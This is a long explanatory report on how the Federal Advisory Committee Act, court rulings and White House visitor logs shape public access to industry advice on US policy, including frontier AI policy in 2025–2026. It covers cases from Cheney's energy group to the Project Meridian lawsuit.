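The consultant rule lasted twelve years for groups close to the president. In January 2001, President George W. Bush created an energy policy group under Vice President Dick Cheney and named only federal officials to it. The group reported five months later. The nonprofit Judicial Watch sued on July 16, 2001 (D.C. Circuit, 2003). Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, claimed that energy executives had taken part so fully that they were de facto members.

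The trial judge let the plaintiffs demand documents to test the claim, and a divided appeals panel declined to stop him. Judge Randolph, dissenting in *In re Cheney*, wrote that FACA had long "teetered on the edge of constitutionality" when applied to committees that advise the president. The Justice Department argued in its Supreme Court brief that Congress had never meant to regulate every consultation between officials and outsiders.

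In *Cheney v. U.S. District Court* (2004), the Supreme Court objected to the document requests, which it said asked for "everything under the sky", according to FindLaw's *The Decision Dismissing the Lawsuit Against Vice President Dick Cheney*. The justices did not decide whether FACA applied. They told the appeals court to take the separation of powers more seriously and invited it to reconsider whether outsiders could become committee members just by taking part.

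Randolph (2005), writing for all eight judges who heard *In re Cheney*, held that a committee in the Executive Office of the President consists wholly of federal officials as long as no outsider has a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. An outsider may give an important presentation and change the committee's mind without becoming a member, much as an aide may strongly influence a senator without sitting on the Senate committee. The plaintiffs had pointed to staff meetings with industry, but the government described these as forums for collecting individual views.

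According to the opinion, a president who wants confidential advice can easily get it by appointing only officials and inviting outsiders to talk to them. This reading of the word "member" is sensible, but it is a poor test for influence, because a company that writes the first draft of a policy can usually shape it without a vote.

The ruling's scope is less clear. It concerned a committee in the Executive Office of the President, and the judges read the statute strictly because of the president's constitutional position. A plaintiff challenging a Commerce Department group could still argue that the 1993 consultant rule applies to it.

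All three courts read the Act narrowly to avoid deciding whether a broader reading would be constitutional. Congress could rewrite the definition, but it would not know how much of the new version courts would uphold.

### Five questions that decide coverage

Together, the statute and the rulings give five questions to ask in order. FACA applies only if the answers to the first four are yes and the answer to the last is no.

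1. Did a statute, the president or an agency set the group up, or does the government run it as it runs its own committees?
2. Is anyone in it not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee?
3. Does that person count as a member? Near the president this takes a vote or a veto. In an agency, full and regular participation may be enough.
4. Do officials want advice from the group as a group, with a fixed membership and a specific purpose?
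5. Does an exemption apply?

Suppose the commerce secretary writes to the heads of seven frontier AI firms, names them the Frontier Release Panel, and asks them to recommend by majority vote which models the government should review before release. They meet monthly for a year. The Act applies because the secretary created the panel, its voting members come from outside government, they make joint recommendations on one task, and Commerce has no exemption. The panel therefore needs a charter, open meetings and public papers, and the Act's balance requirement gives critics of the industry a strong argument for seats.

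Each row below changes one fact and leaves the rest alone.

| What changes | Does FACA apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary phones the seven executives separately and asks each the same question | No | Individual advice, not a group's (Silberman) |
| The firms form the panel themselves, pay for it and send in its recommendations | Probably not | Private origin, no federal money or management (U.S. Supreme Court) |
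| A consulting firm under contract picks the members and writes the report | Probably not | The agency neither forms nor manages the panel |
| Officials hold all the votes, the group sits in the White House, and the executives attend every meeting | No | No outside vote or veto (Randolph) |
| The same group sits at Commerce | Unsettled | The consultant rule may survive in agencies |
| The executives become temporary federal employees | Unsettled | The 1993 ruling left this open |
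| Homeland Security creates the panel and its secretary exempts it | No | A separate statute allows the exemption |
| The secretary closes every session because the subject is classified | Yes | Notice, charter, minutes and an annual summary remain |

In the first row, the secretary can hear the same seven opinions, but the public gets none of the papers. Much of the contact over the voluntary framework in 2026 seems to have taken this form. No public account describes a joint recommendation from the firms that commented on the draft, and the text presented at the August 4 briefing was already finished. If officials never asked the firms for collective advice, FACA did not require them to open any meetings or papers to the public.

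### Exemptions and workarounds

The statute exempts committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve establishes or uses. It also exempts those of the Director of National Intelligence's office if the director finds that national security makes compliance impossible. It does not exempt the National Security Agency, which decides which AI models the voluntary framework covers, so any formal panel of outsiders the agency created would need a charter, though it could close most of its meetings.

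Temporary appointments are a less certain way to qualify for the exclusion. A special government employee is someone the government takes on, paid or unpaid, for up to 130 days in a year. In the health care case, the government argued that such people can be "full-time" on the days they work. The court doubted this but did not decide the question. Congress has since added permanent part-time employees to the exclusion, which suggests that temporary ones don't qualify automatically.

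Groups convened by federal contractors are more securely exempt from FACA. The congressional report on the final bill stated that the act does not apply to organizations with federal contracts, and the Supreme Court relied on that passage in 1989. A year later, in *Food Chemical News v. Young*, the appeals court in Washington exempted an expert panel that a scientific federation had convened under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The federation, not the agency, had picked the members and run the panel.

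The Department of Homeland Security, which helps lead the voluntary framework, has the broadest exemption. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the secretary exempt any advisory committee created under that section. The department must publish a notice giving the committee's purpose and members, but it does not have to disclose what the members ask for.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the department to create its AI Safety and Security Board under section 871, so the board could be exempted from FACA. In April 2024 the department announced 22 members, including the heads of several frontier AI firms. Naming them met most of section 871's requirements. FACA would also have required the board to hold open meetings and make its working papers public. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees the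 same week.

The same exemption had covered the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council since 2006. The council let companies that run power grids, banks and telephone networks discuss threats with officials in private. The department abolished it in March 2025, and some of the companies then worried that giving joint advice might require open meetings. Trade publications reported in early 2026 that the department was preparing a replacement. The companies' worry is decent evidence that FACA affects behavior when no exemption is available, although it may stop discussions rather than open them to the public.

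### The president's science advisers

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the most visible group of technology executives advising the president, falls under the Act. The U.S. Code lists it among the committees that President Biden continued until September 2025, with the Energy Department responsible for it. Trump replaced Biden's council with a new one in January 2025. The new council will expire in January 2027 unless he extends it. In March 2026 he appointed members including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, with David Sacks as a co-chair.

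The rules on notice, open sessions and minutes apply when the council meets to agree on a report, but not when one of its members calls the president, because he is then giving advice as an individual. For this reason, the Act did not cover Sacks's call to Trump on the morning of the postponed signing in May, or Huang's meeting with Trump and Lutnick before the August briefing. Membership may make such conversations easier to get, but the council's public record covers only the formal sessions.

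### Whether the Act has constrained influence

Judge Silberman observed in 1993 that courts seldom find a group to be an advisory committee over the executive branch's objection. He also doubted, in a footnote, that FACA's balance requirement gives judges any standard they could apply. If he was right, courts could not enforce the part of FACA most directly aimed at industry dominance.

The lawsuits also came too late for anyone to answer the advice. Clinton's task force shut down on May 30, 1993, before the appeals court had ruled. Congress had already given up on the health plan by December 1994, when Lamberth (1994) found the case "almost" moot in *Association of American Physicians v. Clinton*. Cheney's group finished its report in 2001, and the litigation ended in 2005. The agency heads whom the plaintiffs had sued did comply with orders to produce information, which helped to record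 the contacts well after the policy was settled.

The government reported 1,020 advisory committees in 1988, well below the 1972 estimates. They held more than 3,500 meetings and cost $92 million. There were still around a thousand committees in the early 2020s, and Trump ordered further cuts in February 2025. Congress wanted fewer committees, so in one sense the Act worked. But the number would also have fallen if officials had learned to take advice in forms the Act does not cover.

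When committees meet in public, researchers can at least measure influence. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings. At 73 percent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, yet only about 1 percent of members stepped aside. Excluding the conflicted voters would have made most margins less favorable to the drug under review but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

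The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the agency departed from its committees' votes about 22 percent of the time, usually to be stricter. The drug committees consist mostly of academic doctors who vote on one product at a time, so their record is only a loose guide to how a panel of AI executives would behave. Nobody could run a similar study of the meetings that Cheney's staff held with energy companies, because those meetings produced no public votes or minutes.

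## What lawsuits over advisory groups have changed since 2019

Since 2019, plaintiffs suing over advisory groups have done better in court than those in the Clinton and Cheney cases. Judges have held that FACA covered a national commission on AI, a Justice Department commission on policing and an Energy Department group on climate science. All three still finished their reports. The plaintiffs won access to records, some open meetings and, in one case, a printed notice of the violation, but usually after the advice had reached the officials who sought it.

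### The AI commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should use AI for defense and national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Its 15 members also included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. One was Andy Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, whose conversations with officials preceded the June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

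In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that works on privacy and civil liberties, asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for its records and for advance notice of its meetings. *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine 2020) reports that, by EPIC's count, the commission had held more than a dozen meetings and received over 100 briefings in the previous six months. The commission only acknowledged the request, and EPIC sued two weeks later. Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order the immediate release of records because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

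The government's two main defenses were hard to reconcile. In 2019 it argued that FOIA did not apply because the commission was not an agency. McFadden rejected this in December, and the commission began releasing records. The government then argued that the commission could not be an advisory committee because it was an agency. McFadden rejected that too on June 1, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He noted that the statute that created the commission had exempted a different commission, on cyberspace, from both FOIA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

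The government also argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees, which would have exempted the commission from FACA. McFadden found that Congress had made them temporary employees. He is only one trial judge, but his reading would make it harder for officials to avoid the Act by giving executives short-term appointments.

The ruling came 22 months after Congress created the commission and nine months before its final report was due. EPIC had those nine months only because Congress had extended the commission's life by a year, past its original closing date in October 2020. The commission had already issued a first set of recommendations in March, before it had to open any meetings.

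According to EPIC (2021), the commission then held public meetings and disclosed thousands of pages. EPIC had also urged it in 2020 to propose legal limits on the use of AI. The final report, published in March 2021, called for safeguards on federal uses of AI, but EPIC complained that it offered Congress no substantive limits to enact. EPIC had therefore learned of the work in time to argue with it, but by its own account did not persuade the commission. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the released pages with the final report. One would be worth doing because the commission was an official body that included many technology executives, and its drafts might show whose wording survived.

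### The climate group

In March 2025 the Energy Department formed the Climate Working Group, five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science. Their report was meant for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wanted to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health. That finding is the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. The group delivered its report in May, but the public learned of it only at the end of July, when the EPA proposed the repeal and cited the report 22 times, by the count in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026).

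The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on August 12. Energy Secretary Chris Wright dissolved the group in early September but did not withdraw its report. On September 17, Judge William Young held that FACA applied to the group. He rejected the government's claim that it fell under an exemption for people who meet only to exchange facts or information.

However, the judge refused to stop the agencies from using the report. He reasoned that the plaintiffs had already sent the EPA their comments on the group's findings and could challenge any final rule that relied on those findings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Comments on the proposed repeal closed five days after the ruling.

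Getting the records took much longer. A government shutdown paused the case from October 22 to December 5. Young then told the department to hand over its records by December 22, and the parties argued over what it could withhold. In late January he ordered the release of 19 disputed emails in full, including the names of federal employees who had commented on the draft. He reasoned that because the public had been unable to take part in the group's work, it had a strong interest in knowing who had shaped that work.

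In an email on April 19, 2025, an Energy Department political appointee told the group that its exact task was to update the science behind the endangerment finding, and added that "the EPA team asked that the document be DOE-branded." Five days later, an appointee wrote that the EPA would wait for the work and include it in its rulemaking, and offered to put members in touch with the lawyers drafting the rule. The Environmental Defense Fund chose these excerpts, and the full correspondence may be less clear-cut. But they show, in the officials' own words, who wanted the advice and why, which a log of meetings would not have recorded.

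Young entered final judgment on January 30, 2026, declaring that the group had been subject to FACA and that the government had cured the plaintiffs' injury by disclosing the records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the Act. An agency can apparently request a report, wait for it and base a proposal on it without violating FACA, as long as another department runs the group that writes it.

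Members of Congress immediately used the emails. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026), Representative Zoe Lofgren called the rulemaking "hopelessly tainted" and demanded that the EPA withdraw its proposal. The agency repealed the finding less than three weeks later, in February 2026. But it said it was not relying on the group's report, and it based the final rule on its view that Congress had never authorized such regulation under the Clean Air Act.

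The decision stayed the same, but its justification changed. The lawsuit partly explains the change, since relying on a report that a court had tied to a FACA violation would have given opponents another argument on appeal. But more than 85 scientists had also published a rebuttal of the report, and the proposal already included the legal argument, which could support the repeal without any new science.

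### Police chiefs, club members and drone makers

In January 2020, Attorney General William Barr set up a commission on law enforcement whose members all came from law enforcement. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund sued in April. On October 1, Judge John Bates ruled that the commission had violated FACA's rules on charters, public notice and balanced membership, and he ordered it to stop work until it complied. He later let the commission publish its report on the condition that it include a notice of the violation. The report came out in December 2020, weeks before a new administration took office, so there is no good way to tell whether the notice made anyone trust it less.

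The ruling on balanced membership is still useful. Judge Silberman had doubted that courts could apply that requirement, but Bates readily applied it to a body drawn from one profession. A panel made up only of frontier AI executives would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

The next case more closely resembles the phone calls of May 2026. Soon after President Trump took office in 2017, three members of his Mar-a-Lago club, none of whom worked for the government, began advising leaders of the Department of Veterans Affairs by phone and email and in meetings. The news outlet ProPublica exposed the arrangement in August 2018, and VoteVets, a veterans' advocacy group, sued that month. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court in Washington revived it in 2021, holding that the group as VoteVets described it could count as an advisory committee. Trump had left office by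 then, so the ruling could not affect the advice. But it suggests that a few outsiders with a standing role can fall under the Act even if they have no title.

The same court also ruled that year on a suit EPIC had brought over a Federal Aviation Administration drone advisory committee, whose working groups included many industry members and met in private. The court held that the Act did not cover the working groups because they reported to the committee and not to the government. A committee can therefore let a closed subgroup write its recommendations and then adopt them in an open meeting.

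### The Department of Government Efficiency

When Trump announced the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in November 2024, he said it would advise from outside the government, with Elon Musk as one of its two leaders. Three sets of plaintiffs prepared lawsuits that treated DOGE as an outside committee and filed them on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. But the executive order he signed that day made DOGE a government office inside the Executive Office of the President by renaming an existing unit, the U.S. Digital Service.

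The plaintiffs in two of the three suits dropped their cases, in March and May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. The remaining plaintiffs argue that an advisory committee called DOGE exists separately from the renamed unit. In March 2025 Judge Jia Cobb refused to let them collect evidence early. The government replied that the plaintiffs had not identified a group with a fixed membership that gave collective advice, and later added that Musk, as an adviser to the president, fell within the exclusion for federal employees.

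That last argument is open to doubt, because Musk held a temporary appointment and McFadden had refused to treat temporary commissioners as permanent employees. Both sides finished their briefs on the government's motion to dismiss in June 2025, but Cobb had not decided it when the docket was last updated in July 2026. By then Musk had been out of government for more than a year, and DOGE's planned end date of July 4, 2026, had passed.

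### Project Meridian

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a panel to identify the weapons and technologies the United States will need in future wars. Its leaders are Musk, whose companies include a frontier AI developer; Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril; and former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Safra Catz of Oracle, who sat on the AI commission, is also a member. The panel met in private that day and again on October 1.

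The Project Meridian advisory committee's recommendations could be worth a great deal to its members. *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee* (Obis, 2026) reported that Musk's SpaceX received more than $8 billion in defense contracts in 2026 and Anduril secured about $25 billion. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) noted that both companies could benefit from the panel's advice on autonomous weapons.

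The watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) sued the Department of Defense on November 2. Their complaint, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), calls the panel a "prototypical advisory committee" because Hegseth created it by memo and filled it with outside advisers. Nineteen of its 21 members work in the private sector. The plaintiffs say the Pentagon published no notice of the panel's creation, gave no written reasons for closing its meetings and included nobody who might argue against relying on AI in war.

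The Pentagon's defense will probably depend on MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government and manages the project. Courts have exempted panels that a contractor chooses and runs. Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, told Obis that the department was presenting the project as a contractor's study, which is not how Hegseth's memo describes it. The facts reported so far favor Amey, because Hegseth announced the panel and its leaders himself. The Pentagon's case would be stronger if MITRE had picked most of the members. The department has also said that MITRE applies conflict-of-interest safeguards, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Those safeguards might reduce self-dealing, but they would not open the meetings to the public.

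On November 16 the groups asked the court to halt the panel, preserve its records, cancel Hegseth's memo and bar the Pentagon from relying on its recommendations, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*. The judge had not ruled by early December. The panel's final recommendations are due on January 28, 2027.

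### What a win can order

| Group | From creation to ruling | What the plaintiffs got | What happened to the advice or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission | 22 months | Open meetings and thousands of pages | Final report nine months later, without the limits EPIC wanted |
| Policing commission | 8 months | A halt, then a printed notice of the violation | Report published |
| Veterans Affairs advisers | About 4 years | A revived lawsuit | Advice already given |
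| DOGE | No ruling on the Act by month 18 | Nothing | DOGE worked on unaffected |
| Climate group | 6 months | Records and a declaration | Finding repealed without relying on the report |
| Project Meridian | Pending | Nothing yet | Recommendations due in month 4 |

These results owe a lot to the rules on standing. To sue, a plaintiff needs an injury that a judge can remedy, and in FACA cases that injury is usually the government's refusal to release information. This has been easy to show since 1989, but it is also easy to remedy. Once the Energy Department had released its emails, Judge Young considered the injury remedied, and the plaintiffs had no remaining harm that would justify an order against the report itself.

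An unbalanced panel causes a different kind of injury by excluding people. A plaintiff who has asked for a seat is better placed to show that harm. Two individuals who sued over DOGE had applied to join it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lentini v. Department of Government Efficiency*. POGO wrote to Hegseth in late October asking for a place on Project Meridian and got no reply.

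FACA itself gives nobody a right to sue, as a trial judge held in the drone case in 2019, so plaintiffs have to sue under another law. The Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to set aside an agency's action, which could include the memo that created a panel. But McFadden dismissed EPIC's claims under it because the AI commission could neither make binding decisions nor compel testimony, and so was not an agency under that law. (FOIA defines the word more broadly, which is why EPIC could still get records.) That left mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty. Mandamus works well for duties such as publishing a notice or opening a meeting, but poorly for the requirement that panels be balanced, because officials have a lot of discretion over it.

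The Meridian plaintiffs can use the stronger law because the Defense Department is clearly an agency. That law is usually unavailable to plaintiffs who sue over a group in the president's own office.

Timing depends mostly on emergency orders, which require proof of irreparable harm. Young thought the climate plaintiffs could wait because they had already sent the EPA their comments on the report and could challenge any final rule that relied on it. His reasoning would not apply to Project Meridian, whose recommendations may go straight into budgets and contracts with no proposal to comment on. It also would not have applied to the voluntary framework for AI models, which officials wrote in 60 days without ever publishing a draft.

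The Federal Advisory Committee Act regulates only how the government takes advice, so a court that bans the use of a report can't stop an official from reaching the same conclusion for other reasons.

### Too late, or just useful

The evidence that disclosure mattered is strongest for the climate group. The EPA went from citing the report 22 times to disclaiming it, and the emails showed the public and Congress unusually clearly how two agencies had planned it. EPIC's suit gave outsiders nine months of access to a commission that had worked almost entirely in secret. Barr's commission had to tell its readers that it had broken the law.

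However, no plaintiff in these cases has shown that a lawsuit changed a policy. Commenters on the EPA's proposal could criticize the report but could not quote the emails, which came out four months after the comment period closed. The government sometimes responded to a lawsuit by dissolving the group, as Wright did, which ended the meetings without opening any to the public.

The "too late" case is the better supported of the two, with one qualification. Relying on a secretly produced report was risky for the EPA because it had to justify its repeal in public and defend it in court. Officials who don't have to publish their reasons don't face that risk. They can base an unpublished framework or a private letter to one company on any advice, and outsiders won't know which advice to challenge.

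Secrecy also delays lawsuits. Nobody could sue over the climate group during the four months it was secret, and the veterans' advisers had worked for more than a year before reporters found out about them. Hegseth announced Project Meridian the day he created it, and the watchdogs sued 33 days later, so this case should show what the Act can do when plaintiffs sue early.

They may still run out of time. Hegseth gave the panel 120 days to make its recommendations. If the court rules as quickly as Young did on the question of coverage, it will decide around December 8, seven weeks before the deadline. If it takes as long as McFadden did, it will rule in the summer of 2027. The records would probably take longer in either case. The Energy Department finished handing over its emails 169 days after the plaintiffs sued, or 125 days excluding the pause for the shutdown. At the 125-day pace, the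 public would see Project Meridian's papers in early March, more than five weeks after the recommendations are due.

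## White House visitor logs and records released on request

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies only to groups, but visitor logs and records requests can reveal smaller contacts, such as one executive's appointment with one official or a single email. These records already exist because the Secret Service screens guests and officials write things down, so the legal question is whether the public may see them.

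### How a visit becomes a record

In *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. United States Secret Service*, Garland (2013) described the White House visitor system for the federal appeals court in Washington. Before a guest visits the president's staff, an aide with a White House pass sends the Secret Service details including the guest's name, the date and place of the planned visit, and the name of the aide who asked for clearance, usually through a computer form. The Secret Service uses these details to run a background check. On arrival the guest usually gets a badge, and each swipe at an entrance or exit records the time, date and location. The system covers the White House, the Eisenhower Executive Office Building next door and the New Executive Office Building nearby.

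A log entry does not have to name the visitor's employer or explain the visit. The files the Obama administration published had a space for a description, but staff often left it blank. Names can also mislead. When the White House released its first large batch in October 2009, it warned readers that the William Ayers and Michael Jordan on the list were not the famous ones. A log can therefore show that a visit took place and, less reliably, who came, but it shows almost nothing about what the visitor asked for.

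### Why the logs belong to the president

Since at least 2001, the Secret Service has handed its booking records to the White House every 30 to 60 days. It erased its own copies until 2004, when it began keeping them, partly because of lawsuits. In May 2006, while requests were pending for records of visits by the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, the White House and the Secret Service signed a memorandum declaring that the records were presidential. If so, nobody could request them under FOIA.

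*U.S. Court Rules for White House on Visitors' Records* (2013) describes three district court rulings against the government. The judges reasoned that visitor records were agency records while the Secret Service held them, because it used them to carry out its own legal duty. In August 2009 Judicial Watch requested the records of every visit since Obama's inauguration. It won in the district court, but the appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2013.

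FOIA covers a document if an agency created or obtained it and controlled it at the time of the request. The Secret Service had clearly obtained the visitor records. To decide whether it controlled them, the court considered four factors:

1. Whether the document's creator meant to keep control. The memorandum reserved control to the White House, which favored the government.
2. Whether the agency could use and dispose of the document as it saw fit. The Secret Service could use the records only for screening and then had to hand them over, but it did so under an agreement it had signed. The court found this factor uncertain.
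3. Whether agency staff read or relied on the document. Officers relied on the records to screen every guest, which favored Judicial Watch.
4. Whether the agency had made the document part of its own files. The records sat on a separate system for up to 60 days, and the court found this uncertain too.

If the arguments had been evenly balanced, Judicial Watch would have won, because the government has the burden of proof. Garland instead relied on a rule from cases about Congress, which, like the president, is not covered by FOIA. Under that rule, a document that Congress gives an agency does not become an agency record if Congress clearly intends to keep control of it. The court applied the rule to the president, adding that Congress had deliberately kept the president's appointment calendar out of FOIA and that a full list of visitors would let anyone reconstruct it.

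The weak point in this reasoning is that the White House helped produce the evidence of its control of the visitor logs. Judicial Watch noted that the 2006 memorandum came only four months after requests for the Abramoff records. The court answered that Judicial Watch had not disputed the government's account of its earlier practice, and that officials had signed the memorandum years before the visits in question.

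Judicial Watch did win the records of visits to offices in the complex that FOIA covers. These now include the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the two offices that worked with Anthropic on the June executive order and asked OpenAI to stagger its release. In 2017, the Secret Service still refused Public Citizen's request for the logs of the science office and three others, arguing that the records were presidential. The court had rejected that argument for offices under FOIA four years earlier. Public Citizen sued, and in February 2018 the government settled and agreed to post those offices' logs.

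A reporter can ask the Secret Service for records of visits to the cyber director's office by named employees of an AI firm, but has to know the names because the records don't reliably identify employers. Records of visits to the chief of staff remain closed.

### Publication by choice, 2009 to 2026

Most of the logs that researchers have used became public because a president chose to publish them. After a ruling by Judge Royce Lamberth, the watchdog group CREW and others negotiated a release policy with the Obama White House. From September 15, 2009, the White House published most records 90 to 120 days after they were created. It withheld those whose release would threaten national security or staff safety, or reveal "particularly sensitive meetings" or personal guests of the president's and vice president's families. The staff who submitted a visitor's details also marked whether the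 visit was sensitive, so an official had some power to keep a meeting secret.

On April 14, 2017, the Trump administration ended publication of the logs. White House communications director Mike Dubke cited "grave national security risks" and privacy, according to Financial Advisor. President Biden resumed publication in May 2021 on terms close to Obama's, but the second Trump administration has not continued it. No statute required any of these decisions, so the next president can reverse the policy again without Congress.

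Even Obama's policy would have been too slow for the frontier AI decisions of 2026. Under its delay of 90 to 120 days, records of visits on May 21, when Trump postponed the signing, would have appeared between August 19 and September 18. Officials had finished the voluntary framework by August 1. The log of the August 4 briefing, where companies saw the text, would have come out in November. Records released that late help historians and investigators, but they come too late for excluded companies and civil society groups to respond.

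The delay also means that records of visits in a president's last three months are due for release only after a successor takes office, and the successor may not want to publish them.

### Meetings that leave no entry

The logs cover people who pass through the gates, so officials can keep a meeting out of the logs by holding it elsewhere. In June 2010 The New York Times reported that Obama aides had held many meetings with lobbyists at a Caribou Coffee across from the White House. In February 2011 Politico described meetings in a government townhouse on Jackson Place, just off the grounds. Several lobbyists told Politico they thought officials had chosen the building to keep them out of the logs. The White House said it used the townhouse because it was short of meeting rooms.

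These accounts are decent evidence that the rule moved some contacts off-site, but they don't show how many. Lobbyists were guessing at officials' motives, and nobody counted off-site meetings before September 2009, so there is no baseline. The shift could also work against the policy's purpose, since the meetings most likely to move are the ones officials would least like to explain.

During the pandemic many meetings went online, and in 2021 the Biden White House said it would not publish the names of people who joined virtual meetings. Private homes were another gap in disclosure, as the Secret Service said in 2022 that it had no visitor records for Biden's houses in Delaware.

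The leading case about a private residence concerns Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. In 2017 CREW and other groups sued for the club's visitor records as well as the White House logs. The Secret Service said it had no system for tracking the president's visitors there, and released only the names of 22 people in the Japanese prime minister's party. In an *Opinion and Order* (2018), Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled for the government, and the appeals court in New York affirmed in 2020. Nobody had collected the information in a usable form, so the groups might have received little even if they had won on the legal question.

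Visitor logs do not record phone calls. Even a complete log for May 20 and 21, 2026, would not have shown whether Musk or Zuckerberg called Trump before he postponed the signing.

### What a visit was worth

The main evidence on what companies gained from White House access is still Brown and Huang's study, which matched Obama's visitor logs with company executives. It identified meetings between senior federal officials and top executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed US companies. The 2017 working paper covered 2,286 meetings, slightly fewer than the published version. International Business Times listed the most frequent visitors in the earlier version: David Cote of Honeywell with 30 meetings, Jeff Immelt of General Electric with 22, and Roger Altman of the investment bank Evercore with 21.

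In an average year, about 11 percent of the companies had an executive who visited the White House. These were mostly large companies and accounted for about 40 percent of the total market value. Companies were more likely to get this access if they had given more to Obama's presidential campaigns, spent more on lobbying, held more government contracts or had a larger share of their market.

This pattern makes cause and effect hard to separate, since large and well-connected companies might have done well without any visits. Brown and Huang therefore looked at share prices in the days around each visit. Prices rose by an average of 0.38 percent over 12 days, which would be $380 million for a company worth $100 billion. Companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's gained 0.51 percent, and the others gained 0.27 percent. Prices did not rise significantly around cancelled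 visits, which partly answers the objection that executives visit when their companies are about to report good news.

The extra government contracts that visiting companies won afterwards explain little of the gain. In a research brief on the working paper, Brown and Huang estimated that, at a 12 percent profit margin, these contracts were worth about 0.09 percent of the average company's stock, or about 11 percent of the gain over a 51-day window. The rest must have come from something else, or investors must have expected benefits that the contract data did not capture.

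Access may also help companies through regulation. Brown and Huang found that companies with access were more likely to get favorable regulatory treatment after a meeting, but they measured this by the tone of news about regulation. That is a much rougher measure than a contract's value, and a company that has just met the president's staff may also be better at getting good press. Companies' investment also became less sensitive to political uncertainty after meetings, which would make sense if executives had learned something about the government's plans.

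In the three days after Trump's unexpected victory in November 2016, shares in companies that had visited Obama's White House did about 0.70 percent worse than shares in similar companies, even after adjusting for campaign contributions, lobbying and existing contracts. The gap was concentrated among companies that had supported Obama. This supports the claim that access had value, since the visiting companies could expect to lose it. But the election also changed investors' expectations about taxes, health care and energy, and companies close to Obama may have been more exposed to those changes in ways the adjustments missed.

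No published study appears to have found that publishing the logs reduced the number of corporate visits or their value. Nearly all the visits studied took place while the policy was in force, so companies gained from visits even though the logs were being published. The gains might have been larger if the visits had been secret, but there is no good comparison. The Obama White House did not apply its policy to visits before September 15, 2009, and released those records only in response to specific requests. The first Trump administration kept its logs closed, so researchers could not see visits to the president's own staff, and the second has not published its logs.

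A better test may be possible because the Secret Service has to release visitor logs for the Office of Management and Budget and the science office, whatever the president's policy. A researcher could compare corporate visits to those offices with visits to the White House staff before April 2017, then check whether companies' gains around other documented contacts changed after the president's logs closed.

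### AI executives in the logs

The published logs cover the first years of frontier AI policy, but the best-known visits in that period were already public. In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden briefly joined them. That July, seven companies announced voluntary safety commitments there. A log entry for either event adds an arrival time and perhaps the name of an accompanying staff member.

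The logs would be more useful for unannounced visits, especially by policy staff who dealt with the aides drafting Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of these visits. A researcher could make one by matching company staff lists to the logs, as Brown and Huang did for chief executives. The matching would take some care, because a search of the Obama logs for "Altman" would find Roger Altman's 21 visits, and Sam Altman of OpenAI may appear as Samuel. Researchers could not repeat the share-price part of Brown and Huang's study for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately held during the Biden years.

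The public record for 2025 consists of what the White House announced and what reporters saw. Sam Altman joined Trump at the White House on January 21 to announce Stargate, a data center project. In September he attended a dinner there with Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Both events were meant to attract attention. No equivalent record exists of routine meetings with the president's staff, so the public cannot tell whether AI firms visited more often than they had under Biden.

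### How a records request works

FOIA requests can reveal what was discussed in a contact, which visitor logs rarely do. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent nearly identical requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) is a good example of how to write such a request.

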